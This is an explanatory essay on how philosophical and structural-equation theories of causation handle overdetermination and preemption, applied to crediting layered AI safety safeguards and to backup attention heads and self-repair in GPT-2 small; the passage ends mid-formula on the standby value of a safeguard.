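# Judging whether an AI safety intervention made a difference when outcomes are overdetermined

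## When a cause acts but the outcome would have happened anyway

In the philosophy of causation, an outcome is overdetermined when two or more causes act together and each would have been enough alone. For example, a building burns down after two fires start in it independently, either of which would have destroyed it. Such cases are a problem for the most common way of measuring what an action achieved, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. If only one of the fires had started, the building would still have burned down, so by that measure neither fire did anything.

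Much AI safety work adds protection where some already exists, or does now what somebody else might have done next year. When the harm then fails to occur, a laboratory or funder wants to know whether its effort mattered. The usual measure is *counterfactual impact*, the value of the actual world minus the value of the world without the intervention. If several efforts were each sufficient to prevent the harm, this figure can be zero for every one of them, even though something stopped the harm. Philosophers and lawyers have studied this problem for decades, and computer scientists have since joined them. Their examples mostly involve assassins, poisoners and children throwing rocks, but their methods apply to safety work with little change.

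### A filter and a refusing model

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with two safeguards. The filter, F, is a small program that blocks requests it classes as dangerous. The refusing model, R, is the chatbot's language model, which its developers have trained to refuse dangerous requests on its own. Harm occurs only if both safeguards fail. A user asks how to make a toxic gas at home, and no harm occurs.

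The filter's contribution depends on how the two safeguards are arranged. In a *parallel* system, the company's servers send every request to both safeguards at once and withhold the answer if either is triggered. This request triggers both. In a *standby* system, the filter checks each request first, and only those it lets through reach the model. Here the filter blocks the request before it reaches the model, which would have refused it.

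The simplest way to settle such questions is the but-for test, under which X made a difference to Y if Y would not have happened but for X. Courts rely on this test, and so, in effect, do people who run controlled experiments. In the parallel system, switching off either the filter or the model's refusal leaves the other to stop the request. In the standby system, switching off the filter sends the request to the model, which refuses it. The filter therefore fails the but-for test in both systems.

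The parallel system is a case of overdetermination. The standby system is a case of *preemption*, in which one cause produces the outcome and so prevents another, the *backup*, from producing it. Here the backup is the model. It seems natural to say that the filter in the standby system did stop the request, whatever the test's result, and most theories of causation since the 1970s have tried to account for that intuition.

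### Lewis and the two assassins

The modern discussion starts with a 1973 paper by the philosopher David Lewis. "We think of a cause as something that makes a difference," Lewis wrote, in a passage that opens the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). Lewis's advance was to define "what would have happened" precisely. He ranked possible worlds, meaning all the ways the world might have gone, by how closely they resemble the actual one. "If A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but without C. An event e *causally depends* on an event c when both happened and e would not have happened without c.

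The comparison has to hold the past fixed until just before c. For the filter, that means a world just like ours until the request arrives, when the filter misses it. An evaluator should not reason that the filter would have missed it only if the company had neglected safety for years, in which case the model would also have been badly trained and harm would have followed. Lewis called this backtracking and excluded it because it makes two effects of a common cause look like cause and effect.

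Lewis did not simply equate causation with dependence, because of cases like this one. Two assassins agree that one of them will shoot a dictator, and both take aim. Assassin A fires, and B, seeing this, does not. B would have fired if A had not, so the death does not depend on what A did, even though A killed the dictator.

Lewis's solution was to look at the events between A's taking aim and the death. By the time A's bullet is in the air, B has already stood down, so if the bullet vanished at that moment, the dictator would live. The death therefore depends on the bullet in flight, which depends on A's having taken aim. Lewis defined a cause as an event connected to the outcome by a chain of such dependences, whether or not the outcome depends on the event directly. This makes A a cause of the death but not B, since no such chain connects B to it.

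The repair works only if the backup is cut off before the outcome occurs. Collins's *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption* describes a counterexample. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. If Suzy's rock were removed at any point in its flight, Billy's would still break the bottle, so there is no intermediate event on which the shattering depends and no chain can be built. Philosophers call this *late* preemption, because nothing cuts off the backup until the outcome occurs, and they call the assassins' case *early* preemption.

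On this point the standby filter may be closer to Suzy than to the assassins. If the filter had flagged the request but the server had then lost the flag, the request would have gone to the model, which would have refused it. Safety doesn't depend on any single step in the filter's work, because the model is still there to refuse the request, unlike the assassin who lowers his rifle and goes home.

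Lewis considered describing the outcome so finely that a slightly later shattering counts as a different event, but he rejected that solution, and by 2000 he had replaced his original theory with a different one. He set aside symmetrical overdetermination, which is the parallel system's problem, because he argued that people have no clear judgement about such cases for a theory to match. That policy is reasonable for a metaphysician but not much use to a company that has to pay for two safeguards.

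### Writing the system as equations

Most current work uses *structural equations*, a technique that social and biomedical scientists had employed since the 1930s and 1940s and that the computer scientist Judea Pearl put into its modern form in a book of 2000. The analyst picks variables for the events of interest and writes one equation for each, stating how its value follows from the others. Let F = 1 if the filter blocks the request, R = 1 if the model refuses it, and S = 1 if no harm occurs, with 0 in each case for the opposite. With ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the two systems are:

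- Parallel: F = 1, R = 1, S = F ∨ R
- Standby: F = 1, R = ¬F, S = F ∨ R

The two systems differ only in the middle equation. In the parallel system R has its own value, while in the standby system the model acts exactly when the filter does not. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, uses the same equations as the standby system to describe an assassin who poisons a victim's coffee and a backup who would have done it otherwise. The filter corresponds to the assassin, the model to the backup, and safety to the death.

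To find out what would have happened without the filter, we replace the equation for F with F = 0 and leave the other equations unchanged. In the standby system, R becomes 1 and S stays at 1. This is the but-for test again, and it gives the same answer. But the equations also let us change F while holding R at any value we choose, which the but-for test does not.

Joseph Halpern and Pearl built a definition of *actual cause* (an event that in fact helped to produce the outcome, whether or not the outcome depended on it) on this possibility in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. In the simplified version, an event or group of events X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

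- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happened.
- AC2: There is a set of other variables W, with actual values w, and some alternative value x′, such that changing X to x′ while holding W at w makes φ false. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant details from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. AC2 is the main condition. The set W may be empty, and AC2 is then the but-for test, so everything that passes the but-for test is also an actual cause. When W is not empty, the analyst may hold its variables fixed only at their actual values. The 2001 and 2005 versions also allowed other values, with some restrictions.

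In the parallel system, F = 1, R = 1 and S = 1. The filter's block is not a cause by itself, because if F is set to 0, R is still 1 and so S is still 1, whether or not R is frozen at its actual value. F = 1 alone therefore fails AC2, and by symmetry so does R = 1. Setting both F and R to 0 makes S = 0, and since neither change is enough alone, the pair is minimal. The cause of safety is the filter's block and the model's refusal together, and each of them is *part of a cause*. Halpern's own example is a forest fire that an arsonist's match and a bolt of lightning would each have started. If the fire had needed both, each would have been a cause in its own right, so the definition distinguishes cases where either was enough from cases where both were necessary.

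In the standby system, the actual values are F = 1, R = 0 and S = 1. R is 0 because the model did not refuse anything. If we hold R at 0 and change F to 0, both safeguards are at 0, so S = 0 and harm follows. The filter's block by itself is therefore an actual cause.

In the frozen scenario, the request gets past the filter and reaches a model that, for no reason, does not refuse. Nobody thinks this would have happened. Freezing R separates what the filter did from what would have replaced it, but the result does not predict what would have happened without the filter.

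The method also works on less tidy cases. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) describe an invented bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and rejected her, and if her credit had been good, it would have rejected her without checking, so the but-for test finds no cause. But if we hold fixed the fact that Alice never failed a credit check and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender was the cause. Urbaniak and colleagues also note that existing definitions give only a yes or no, that the search for a suitable W grows exponentially with the number of variables, and that the definitions were developed mainly for deterministic systems. They replace the search with random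 sampling and the yes-or-no verdict with a score. An older measure, the degree of responsibility, scores a candidate cause as 1/(k+1), where k is the number of other things that would have to change before the candidate became decisive.

### How much depends on the choice of variables

The verdicts depend on how the analyst writes the causal model. Halpern shows how much this choice can matter with a variation on the forest fire example, which also applies to the filter. An analyst can add a variable, B, to the parallel system, where B is 1 if the model stops the request without help from the filter. Then B = ¬F ∧ R (∧ is "and"), and S = F ∨ B. The facts haven't changed, but B is actually 0, and the analyst may now freeze it there. Setting F = 0 with B frozen makes S = 0, so the filter is now a cause by itself, and the model's refusal is no longer even part of a cause. An analyst who wanted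 to credit the model's refusal instead could add the mirror-image variable and reverse the result. With separate variables for "filter only", "model only" and "both", each safeguard is a full cause.

Halpern considers this a strength. Someone who puts the mechanism into the model presumably cares which mechanism operated. That seems right for an honest inquirer, but the team that built the filter and the team that trained the model can each write down true equations that favour their own work. Hitchcock calls the choice of an appropriate model "more a matter of art than science". Anyone who reads a claim about what caused a good outcome should therefore ask which variables the model includes and whether the other side would have accepted them.

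A related difficulty arises when there was no threat. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, but the assassin has had a change of heart and never added the poison. The victim survives, but most people would say the bodyguard did not save a life. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, the antidote is nonetheless a cause of the survival. Under the modified definition, the antidote alone is not a cause, but the antidote and the change of heart together are, since the victim would have died if neither had happened. Halpern finds this not so unreasonable, and notes that one can exclude the antidote by refusing to consider scenarios less normal than what actually happened. On a day when nobody sends a dangerous request, calling a filter even "part of a cause" seems generous. But excluding the filter because an attack would have been abnormal presupposes how likely an attack was, which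 is what a safety team most wants to know.

In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright set out a test for overlapping causes. An event is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of conditions that actually held and was enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without the event. In the parallel system, the filter's block forms such a set by itself, because it is enough for safety and removing it leaves the set empty. So the block is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the model's refusal. In the standby system, the filter's block is a cause, but the model is not, because it did nothing. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, turned Wright's idea into a formal definition, proved that its causes are always single events, and gave conditions under which it agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition. Whether two parallel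 safeguards are two causes or two parts of one matters when people count causes to divide the credit.

### A filter or a switch?

All this treats the standby filter as blocking requests. One could also describe it as routing them, since a request either gets a stock refusal from the filter or goes on to the model and is refused there. The filter then resembles a railway switch on a line whose two tracks rejoin further on. The switch determines the train's route, but few people would call it a cause of the train's arrival.

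Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, argue that definitions have gone wrong here because causation has two sides. *Dependence* is whether the effect would change if the cause were different. *Production* is the passing of influence from cause to effect through the steps between them. Suzy's throw produced the shattering, although the shattering did not depend on it. In their switch example, a switch sends current through one of two circuits, C1 = S and C2 = ¬S, either of which lights the lamp. Halpern's modified definition counts the switch as a cause because flipping it while the idle circuit is held at 0 turns the lamp off. A rival definition by Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens correctly excludes the switch, but only by also excluding Suzy's throw, since Billy's backup would have produced the shattering as well. A later version by Beckers, built on Wright's test,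 counts both Suzy's throw and the switch as causes.

Their own definition has three conditions for a cause. First, changing the cause must change the outcome under some setting of other variables, and the analyst may adjust only variables that the change does not affect. Second, a path must lead from the cause to the outcome on which every intermediate step is itself a cause. Third, the alternative value of the cause must not be able to meet the same conditions. The definition works smoothly for parallel safeguards, counting each as a cause by itself. Altering the filter does not affect the model's refusal, so the analyst may set the refusal to 0, and safety then depends on the filter.

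Surprisingly, the filter is *not* a cause in the standby system, written as F = 1, R = ¬F, S = F ∨ R. Changing F changes R, so R cannot be adjusted. With nothing else to adjust, removing the filter leaves S at 1. Lee and Bareinboim accept this result. They point out that a preempting cause and a switch have the same equations at that level of detail, so any definition that rejects switches must also reject preempting causes.

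To recover the filter as a cause, the analyst must describe the mechanism in more detail. Let D = 1 if the model is disposed to refuse such requests, which its training settles beforehand. Let FB = 1 if the filter stops the request and RB = 1 if the model does. Then FB = F, RB = D ∧ ¬FB and S = FB ∨ RB, which is the same structure as the Suzy and Billy example. D does not change with the filter, so the analyst may set it to 0. If the filter is then removed as well, nothing stops the request. The filter is therefore a cause, and its influence runs from F through FB to S. D is not a cause, because its only path to S runs through RB, which was 0.

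Lee and Bareinboim describe their definition as the first within this framework to handle switches, preemption and overdetermination correctly, and it does handle those three test cases correctly. So far it covers only single causes, and they leave groups of causes for later work. Analysts still have to choose which variables to include. If anything, the definition makes that choice more visible, because whether the filter stopped the request or merely routed it depends on how much of the path they include in the causal model.

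### A defence of the but-for test

Every definition so far assumes that Suzy broke the bottle and that any theory that denies this is wrong. The philosopher Robert Northcott rejected that starting point in his 2021 paper *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*. Northcott had given people several stories with the same structure, in which one event brings about an outcome that a backup would otherwise have brought about. About 40 people per story rated their agreement that the earlier event was a cause, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree).

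| Story | What happened | What would have happened otherwise | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meteorites | A meteorite shatters a window | A second one, just behind, would have shattered it | 2.24 |
| Soccer | Thunder ends a match early and the leading player wins under the rules | The same player would soon have won anyway | 4.62 |
| War | A small country attacks first and war begins | Its large neighbour was about to invade | 5.02 |
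| Hotel coupon | A guest hands back a drinks coupon, which the receptionist gives to a new guest | The receptionist had plenty of other coupons | 5.59 |
| Baseball | A fielder catches a ball that was heading towards the moon | Gravity would have brought it down | 5.80 |

The meteorite story is the only one in which people's judgments match the textbook answer. In the other four, their judgments agree with the but-for test. They say the earlier event did not cause the outcome (or, for the fielder, did not prevent the ball from reaching the moon), because the outcome would have happened anyway. Northcott concludes that some of these intuitions must be illusions, and proposes that the faulty ones are those about meteorites and Suzy. Because overdetermination is rare, it normally works to call something a cause if it is the kind of thing that produces such effects. This rule of thumb misleads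 people when there is a backup, unless the story makes it obvious that the outcome was inevitable.

Northcott supports this reading by pointing to science. Controlled trials, natural experiments and most statistical methods for finding causes look for differences, and knowing about differences tells people how to intervene. A three-page definition written to match every intuition about rock throwing loses this practical use. One objection is that a vandal whose brick arrives first is surely responsible for the broken window. Northcott replies that moral responsibility depends on intentions and the riskiness of an act as well as on causation, so responsibility and causation do not always go together.

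The survey does show that appeals to "what everyone would say" about preemption rest on a narrow range of examples, but it cannot show which answers are the illusions. Northcott concedes that the data fit equally well with the opposite reading, on which people are wrong about the coupon and right about the meteorites, and calls the experimental support for the theory of illusions preliminary. Northcott favors the theory because of the wider argument from scientific practice. Of the features Northcott varied, the one that changed the answers most, by almost 2.5 points, was whether the story involved bringing something about or preventing it. People were much less willing to credit an event with preventing an outcome when a backup would have prevented it anyway. This finding bears directly on safety work, which consists mostly of preventing things.

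### What to do next, who deserves credit, what explains the outcome

People who ask "did it make a difference?" may want advice, a verdict on somebody, or an explanation, and separating these requests reduces this disagreement.

Advice about what to do next depends on the but-for comparison. According to Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, all the founders of causal decision theory, the standard account of choice by consequences, relied on counterfactuals. In its simplest form, the theory tells an agent to choose the act A with the highest value of Σ P(A □→ O) · V(O), which is the probability that each possible outcome O would result if one did A, multiplied by how good O is and summed over all outcomes. The sum does not depend on whether A would count as an actual cause of O. Hedden (2023), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, had argued that this is a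 rival to causal decision theory, and a better one, partly because in overdetermined cases an act can cause a good outcome that would have come about regardless. Gallow replies that the causal theorists had meant the counterfactual version all along. The two disagree largely about the name, and neither would advise anyone to give something up just to cause an outcome that would have happened anyway.

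A company deciding whether to keep its filter should therefore ask what would happen to next year's requests without it, including those the model would miss. Knowing that the filter was the actual cause of safety on one afternoon, or that it was redundant then, does not settle this. In the abstract for the talk *Actual Causation, Causal Paths, and Plans*, Hitchcock argues that causal paths do not matter for one-shot decisions but are crucial for plans with multiple steps. For example, a company that plans to retrain the model in spring and retire the filter in summer needs to know which requests the model and the filter have each been stopping.

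Assigning credit or blame requires knowing which cause acted. Fischer (2023), in *Actual Causation and the Challenge of Purpose*, points out that someone who wants to save the bottle gains nothing from distinguishing Suzy from Billy, since both must be stopped. Someone who thinks wrongdoers deserve punishment for what they have done needs the distinction, because only Suzy broke the bottle. Fischer suspects that no single concept of actual cause can serve both purposes and that people may need more than one. Like the person saving the bottle, an attacker probing the chatbot has to deal with both safeguards. A manager awarding a bonus for that afternoon's block needs to know which safeguard was responsible for it.

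Credit and blame also depend on what people were expected to do. If a gardener and the Queen both fail to water someone's flowers, the flowers' death depends equally on both omissions, yet many people blame only the gardener, whose job it was. When contributors share credit, as funders do, a yes-or-no verdict is too coarse, so some analysts use the Shapley value from game theory, which is a contributor's average added value over all the orders in which the contributors could have joined.

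An explanation describes how an outcome actually came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that historians trace an event back link by link, and the links are informative even if another route would have led to the same outcome. For example, the user got no recipe because the filter matched a phrase in the request. That is true and would help an engineer, although the model would have refused anyway. But what the explanation must include depends on the contrast behind the question. If someone asks why the request stopped at the filter rather than at the model, it is enough to describe the filter. If they ask why no harm occurred rather than some, the answer also has to mention the model, even though it did nothing in this case.

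## Backup components in language models, where the alternative can be run

To judge what the filter achieved, an evaluator has to imagine what would have happened without it, but researchers can directly test what a language model does without one of its parts. The model is a fixed calculation, so they can run it on a sentence, run it again on the same sentence with a part of the model removed, and compare the outputs. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, notes that finding out which of two causes burned down a house would take a time machine, and that researchers effectively have one for language models.

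Researchers call the removal of a part *ablation*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research into the inner workings of AI models, defines a component as necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. This is equivalent to the but-for test, so it also fails when there is a backup.

The components here are *attention heads*. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each of its layers adds something to that list. An attention head is a small unit within a layer that gives each earlier token a weight and copies information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads. After the last layer, the model scores every possible next token, and a higher score means a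 higher probability.

To ablate a head, researchers replace its output with zeros, its average output, or its output on unrelated text. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a head's usual level of output. They used the head's average output over similar sentences with other names, which removes the information about which name was present but keeps the information that there was one.

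### Eleven heads and one name

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that stop just before a name, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer here is "Mary", and the margin is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

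Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 attention heads. Some detect that one name occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and three *name movers* copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. But when the researchers ablated all three name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads were now supplying the name. The researchers called the eight most influential of these *backup name movers*. They guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random and so favours networks that can tolerate losing parts.

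*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same heads again, using zeros and a slightly different set of sentences. Its margin started at 2.57.

| Heads removed | Fall in margin, adding up single removals | Fall in margin, removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads together does 1.9 times the damage predicted from removing each one alone. For a random set of the same size, the prediction roughly matches the actual damage. The model still picks the right name 71% of the time without the 11 heads, so they are not the whole mechanism.

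The second row is odd because removing the backups does about as much damage as removing the name movers. To tell the two groups apart, an evaluator would have to look at what each adds to the final scores. In the intact model, the three name movers add 2.52 to the margin and the eight backups add 0.57. When the name movers are removed, the backups add 1.68. The backups are therefore neither pure standbys nor equal partners of the name movers.

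The backups also make up for only about half of the loss, although their name suggests they replace all of it. They add 1.11 more to the margin than before, while the other 133 heads, which together had lowered the margin by 0.77, now raise it by 0.39.

Testing for an actual cause under Halpern's definition means considering what would happen if the cause were absent and the backup stayed as it was. This was only a thought experiment for the filter, but Gong and colleagues ran it on GPT-2. They removed the three name movers and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by about 0.85, which is 0.57 more than the 0.28 drop in the but-for test, where the backups could compensate.

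### Finding a backup by removing what it backs up

In GPT-2 small, researchers already knew which heads were the backups. Gong and colleagues wanted a method that would find them without being told. It takes the main heads as given and tests each of the other 141 heads as follows:

1. Remove the candidate from the intact model and measure how far the model's predictions move.
2. Remove the three main heads and treat the result as the new starting point.
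3. Remove the candidate from this damaged model and measure how far the predictions move now.
4. Subtract the first measurement from the second, and rank the candidates by the difference.

The score of a candidate u, given a set S of main heads, is E(u | S removed) − E(u | S present). E is the size of the shift in the model's probabilities over all possible next tokens, so computing it doesn't require specifying which names are involved. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is.

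Gong and colleagues graded each ranking by the chance that it places a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.941, while the best standard head-by-head measure taken from the intact model scored 0.665. Most of that gain comes from the subtraction, because measuring only in the damaged model scored 0.758, as that ranking also places heads that were already important in the intact model near the top.

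They also checked whether any damage of similar size would expose the same heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the model. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average score of about 0.40, worse than guessing. To find the backups, one has to remove the particular heads they back up. Even then, only four of the eight known backups appear in the ranking's top eight.

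Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of the intact model can be useless for this purpose. They construct a model in which a signal w reaches the output with strength

q + (1 − q)·b

where q is 1 if the main heads are present and 0 if they are not, and b is the activity of the backup, which is 1 unless someone removes it. A third component, n, is just as active but connects to nothing. With q = 1 the strength is 1 whatever b is. Removing the backup changes nothing, nudging it changes nothing, and its activity is the same as that of n. Any score computed from these three facts must give the backup and the irrelevant part the same value. When q falls to 0, the strength becomes b, and the output depends entirely on the backup, while n still does nothing.

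The proof covers a perfectly dormant backup and an observer who examines each component separately. Neither condition quite holds in GPT-2, because the real backups are partly active in the intact model and an observer can also look at relations between components. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their activity rises and falls with that of the name movers, without removing anything, and this ranking scored 0.93. A ranking by how strongly each head attends to the right name scored 0.96, but it requires knowing what the main heads do. An observer can therefore find dormant backups in an intact system, but only by knowing what they would back up and looking for parts that resemble it. Resemblance is still weaker evidence than removal. Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers together with the heads each method had picked, and their own method's picks came much closer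 than the activity ranking's to reproducing the effect of removing the known backups.

### Does anything switch on?

This compensation is called *self-repair*. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for it in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary text rather than one type of sentence. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right token, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair widely, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from a step that rescales the model's internal numbers to a standard size, which enlarges all the other contributions when one is removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

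Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one, and that the word "repair" is misleading. In their view, the later components were already opposing the main one before it was removed. Removing it leaves them less to oppose, and their reduced opposition looks like help.

An ordinary ablation can't test this idea, because it compares only two conditions. A part that switches on in an emergency and a part that responds in proportion look the same if one sees only the two ends. Ahmad and colleagues therefore turned the main component's signal down in steps. They used pairs of prompts with opposite answers and defined a dose λ, which is +1 when the component carries its normal signal, 0 when it carries nothing that favours either answer, and −1 when it carries the signal from the opposite prompt. An emergency switch should stay flat at first and then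 jump. A constant influence should give a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is the later component's contribution to the right answer, "own" is the part of E that does not depend on the main component, and γ is the strength of the link between the two components. If γ is negative, the later component contributes more as the main one weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a *counterweight*.

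The first test used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that were judging statements true or false. Of 81 small units downstream of the main ones, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range.

They then varied the signal of two of the three name movers in GPT-2 small's name task. Of the ten heads that this change could affect, seven responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. One was the third name mover, which apparently acts as a backup to the other two. The head with the steepest slope, seven times the next steepest, was one that Wang and colleagues had classed as a *negative* name mover. Other researchers had already shown that this head suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. When the name movers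 promote the name less, this head has less to suppress, so the margin holds up even though no backup has taken over.

Gong and colleagues describe a backup as nearly idle until the main heads fail, when it takes over their work. In Ahmad and colleagues' account, the later head follows the same rule before and after the removal and only its input changes, so nothing switches on.

The measurements conflict less than these descriptions do. Gong and colleagues also weakened the name movers in quarter steps. The average effect of removing a backup rose from 0.047 with the name movers intact to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and then 0.104 with them gone. These values lie almost exactly on a straight line that doesn't start at zero. Even the perfectly dormant backup in their proof would produce a straight line if q fell gradually, since the effect of removing it is 1 − q. So a straight line is evidence against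 a threshold, but it does not show that the backup was doing anything beforehand. A negative slope also doesn't mean that a head reduces support for the right answer on balance, since the eight backups add to the margin in the intact model and add more as the name movers weaken.

The two papers seem to disagree about head 10.6. It is Gong and colleagues' main example of a backup, and its direct contribution triples from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues could not distinguish its slope from zero. They left the third name mover free to respond, which may explain the difference, and they measured a head's total effect rather than its direct effect. Their evidence that the relationship is linear is also limited. The test doses lay between the doses used to fit the line, and in the larger models a gentle curve predicted the results better. The GPT-2 result comes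 from ten heads and one task.

A backup head "switches on" in the sense that removing it harms performance more once the main heads are gone, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to remove it. It does not seem to stay inactive until the main heads fail. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, it may also be possible to estimate a backup's strength in advance. Across the ten GPT-2 heads, a measure of how well each is wired to read the name movers' output had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the size of its slope.

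### Removing one thing at a time

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers had adopted Lewis's theory of causation without noticing its known problems. Researchers who remove one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. Mueller treats backup heads as a case of preemption, which is the easier kind of redundancy to detect because a researcher can find the main heads by ablation, then search again with those heads removed to see what now matters. When two components produce the same effect at the same time, the first search reveals neither, so the researcher has to test sets of components. With 144 heads, there are 10,296 pairs and more than 10^43 possible sets.

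Wang and colleagues had encountered this problem when they checked whether their circuit of 26 heads was complete. They removed various sets of those heads from both the circuit and the whole model and compared the results. Random sets revealed no important difference, but a search that built up the worst set one head at a time found differences as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. The model therefore still had unexplained redundancy even after a careful study.

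Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated strict simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Causes in networks usually add up, so removing one usually has some effect. The name movers and their backups fit that description, since removing either group causes a drop of about 0.3, but that drop is far too small to reflect the group's contribution.

In safety work too, if several efforts cover for one another, evaluators who imagine removing them one at a time will undervalue them all. They have to imagine removing them together to see their combined worth. Mueller adds that the error is systematic, because some kinds of behaviour are probably more redundant than others and single removals will hide those most. Similarly, a funder who tests each grant separately will most undervalue work on problems that several capable groups are tackling. Single removals can also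 lead evaluators to overvalue a component. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a component's measured effect includes its interactions with other components. In the GPT-2 name circuit, this hides some heads whose importance depends on others and makes other heads look more important than they are.

The experiment itself cannot be done on historical events. Gong and colleagues scored all 141 candidates with fewer than 300 ablation runs over their 96 sentences. They had a complete list of the parts and could remove any combination, restore it, and try again. A historian has only one course of events to study, no list of everyone who might have stepped in, and no way to weaken a cause by a quarter and see what happens. Mueller remarks that there are many rival theories of causation because counterfactuals are so hard to obtain outside a computer.

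Even when researchers had full control of the model, "without this head" meant different things depending on whether they replaced the head's output with zeros or an average. "Without this grant" is at least as ambiguous, since the money might have gone to nobody, to a typical project or to a close competitor. Historians can sometimes find evidence of a backup that never had to act, such as a rival's dated plans, budget or half-finished prototype.

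## Several safeguards on one model: which one prevented the harm?

A company with several safeguards on one chatbot has better evidence than a historian, but worse evidence than the researchers who studied GPT-2's internal components. It can switch off a safeguard in testing and count what gets through, but it cannot repeat last year's deployment with the same users and one fewer safeguard. Even when people know exactly what each safeguard would have done, they disagree about which one prevented the harm.

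### The catcher and the wall

In 1995 the philosopher Michael McDermott described a person who catches a cricket ball in front of a brick wall, with a window behind the wall. He reported that nearly everyone at first denies that the catch prevented the ball from breaking the window, because the wall would have stopped the ball anyway. But the window would have broken if neither the catcher nor the wall had been there, so at least one of them must have protected it, and the ball never reached the wall. On hearing this, most people change their minds and credit the catcher.

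In a 2000 paper, John Collins replaced the wall with a second catcher, who would have caught the ball if the first had missed. People now readily say that the first catcher saved the window, although the but-for test gives the same answer as before. Collins attributes this to differences in which possibilities people take seriously. Good fielders sometimes drop a ball, so it is easy to imagine the second catcher missing, in which case the first catch would have mattered. A ball passing through a brick wall seems far-fetched. *Of Humean Bondage* (Hitchcock, 2003) reports that Lewis came to a similar view, that whether people call something a cause may depend on which alternatives they consider too remote.

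Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* distinguishes production from dependence, which explains part of the disagreement. Some people credit the catcher because the catch stopped the ball, while others don't because the window would have been safe without it. But both facts stay the same when a second catcher replaces the wall, so the distinction doesn't explain why that swap changes the answer.

Hitchcock argues that such disputes are empty. In one of his examples, Captain orders Assistant to shoot Victim, who hears the order, ducks and survives. Hitchcock's colleagues agreed on what would have happened without the order, but those with a clear opinion split evenly on whether the order caused Victim's survival. The answer would not affect whether Captain deserves praise or acted sensibly. Similarly, settling whether a catcher "prevented" the harm would not help a homeowner decide whether to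 pay for one. The homeowner needs to know how often the backup would fail, which is almost never for a wall and fairly often for a person.

### What a second layer adds

Suppose a company has two safeguards, and each misses 10% of dangerous requests. Either one alone cuts the share that gets through from 100% to 10%, a reduction of 90 percentage points. If they fail independently, the second misses a tenth of what the first lets through, so adding it cuts the share from 10% to 1%, a further reduction of 9 points. If both miss exactly the same requests, 10% still gets through and the second safeguard adds nothing.

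Here are the results for 10,000 dangerous requests when both layers check every one:

| | Independent failures | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers catch it | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| Only the first catches it | 900 | 0 |
| Only the second catches it | 900 | 0 |
| Neither catches it | 100 | 1,000 |

In the independent case, removing either layer lets through 900 more requests, while removing both lets through 9,900 more. Under the but-for test, each layer gets credit for stopping 900 requests, and neither gets credit for the other 8,100. Under Halpern's modified definition, the two catches together caused the safe outcome for those 8,100. In the identical case, both layers get zero credit under the but-for test, and the company could safely drop either one, but not both.

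The *standby value* of a safeguard is its expected worth as something that acts only if the others fail:

standby value = n × h × m × c

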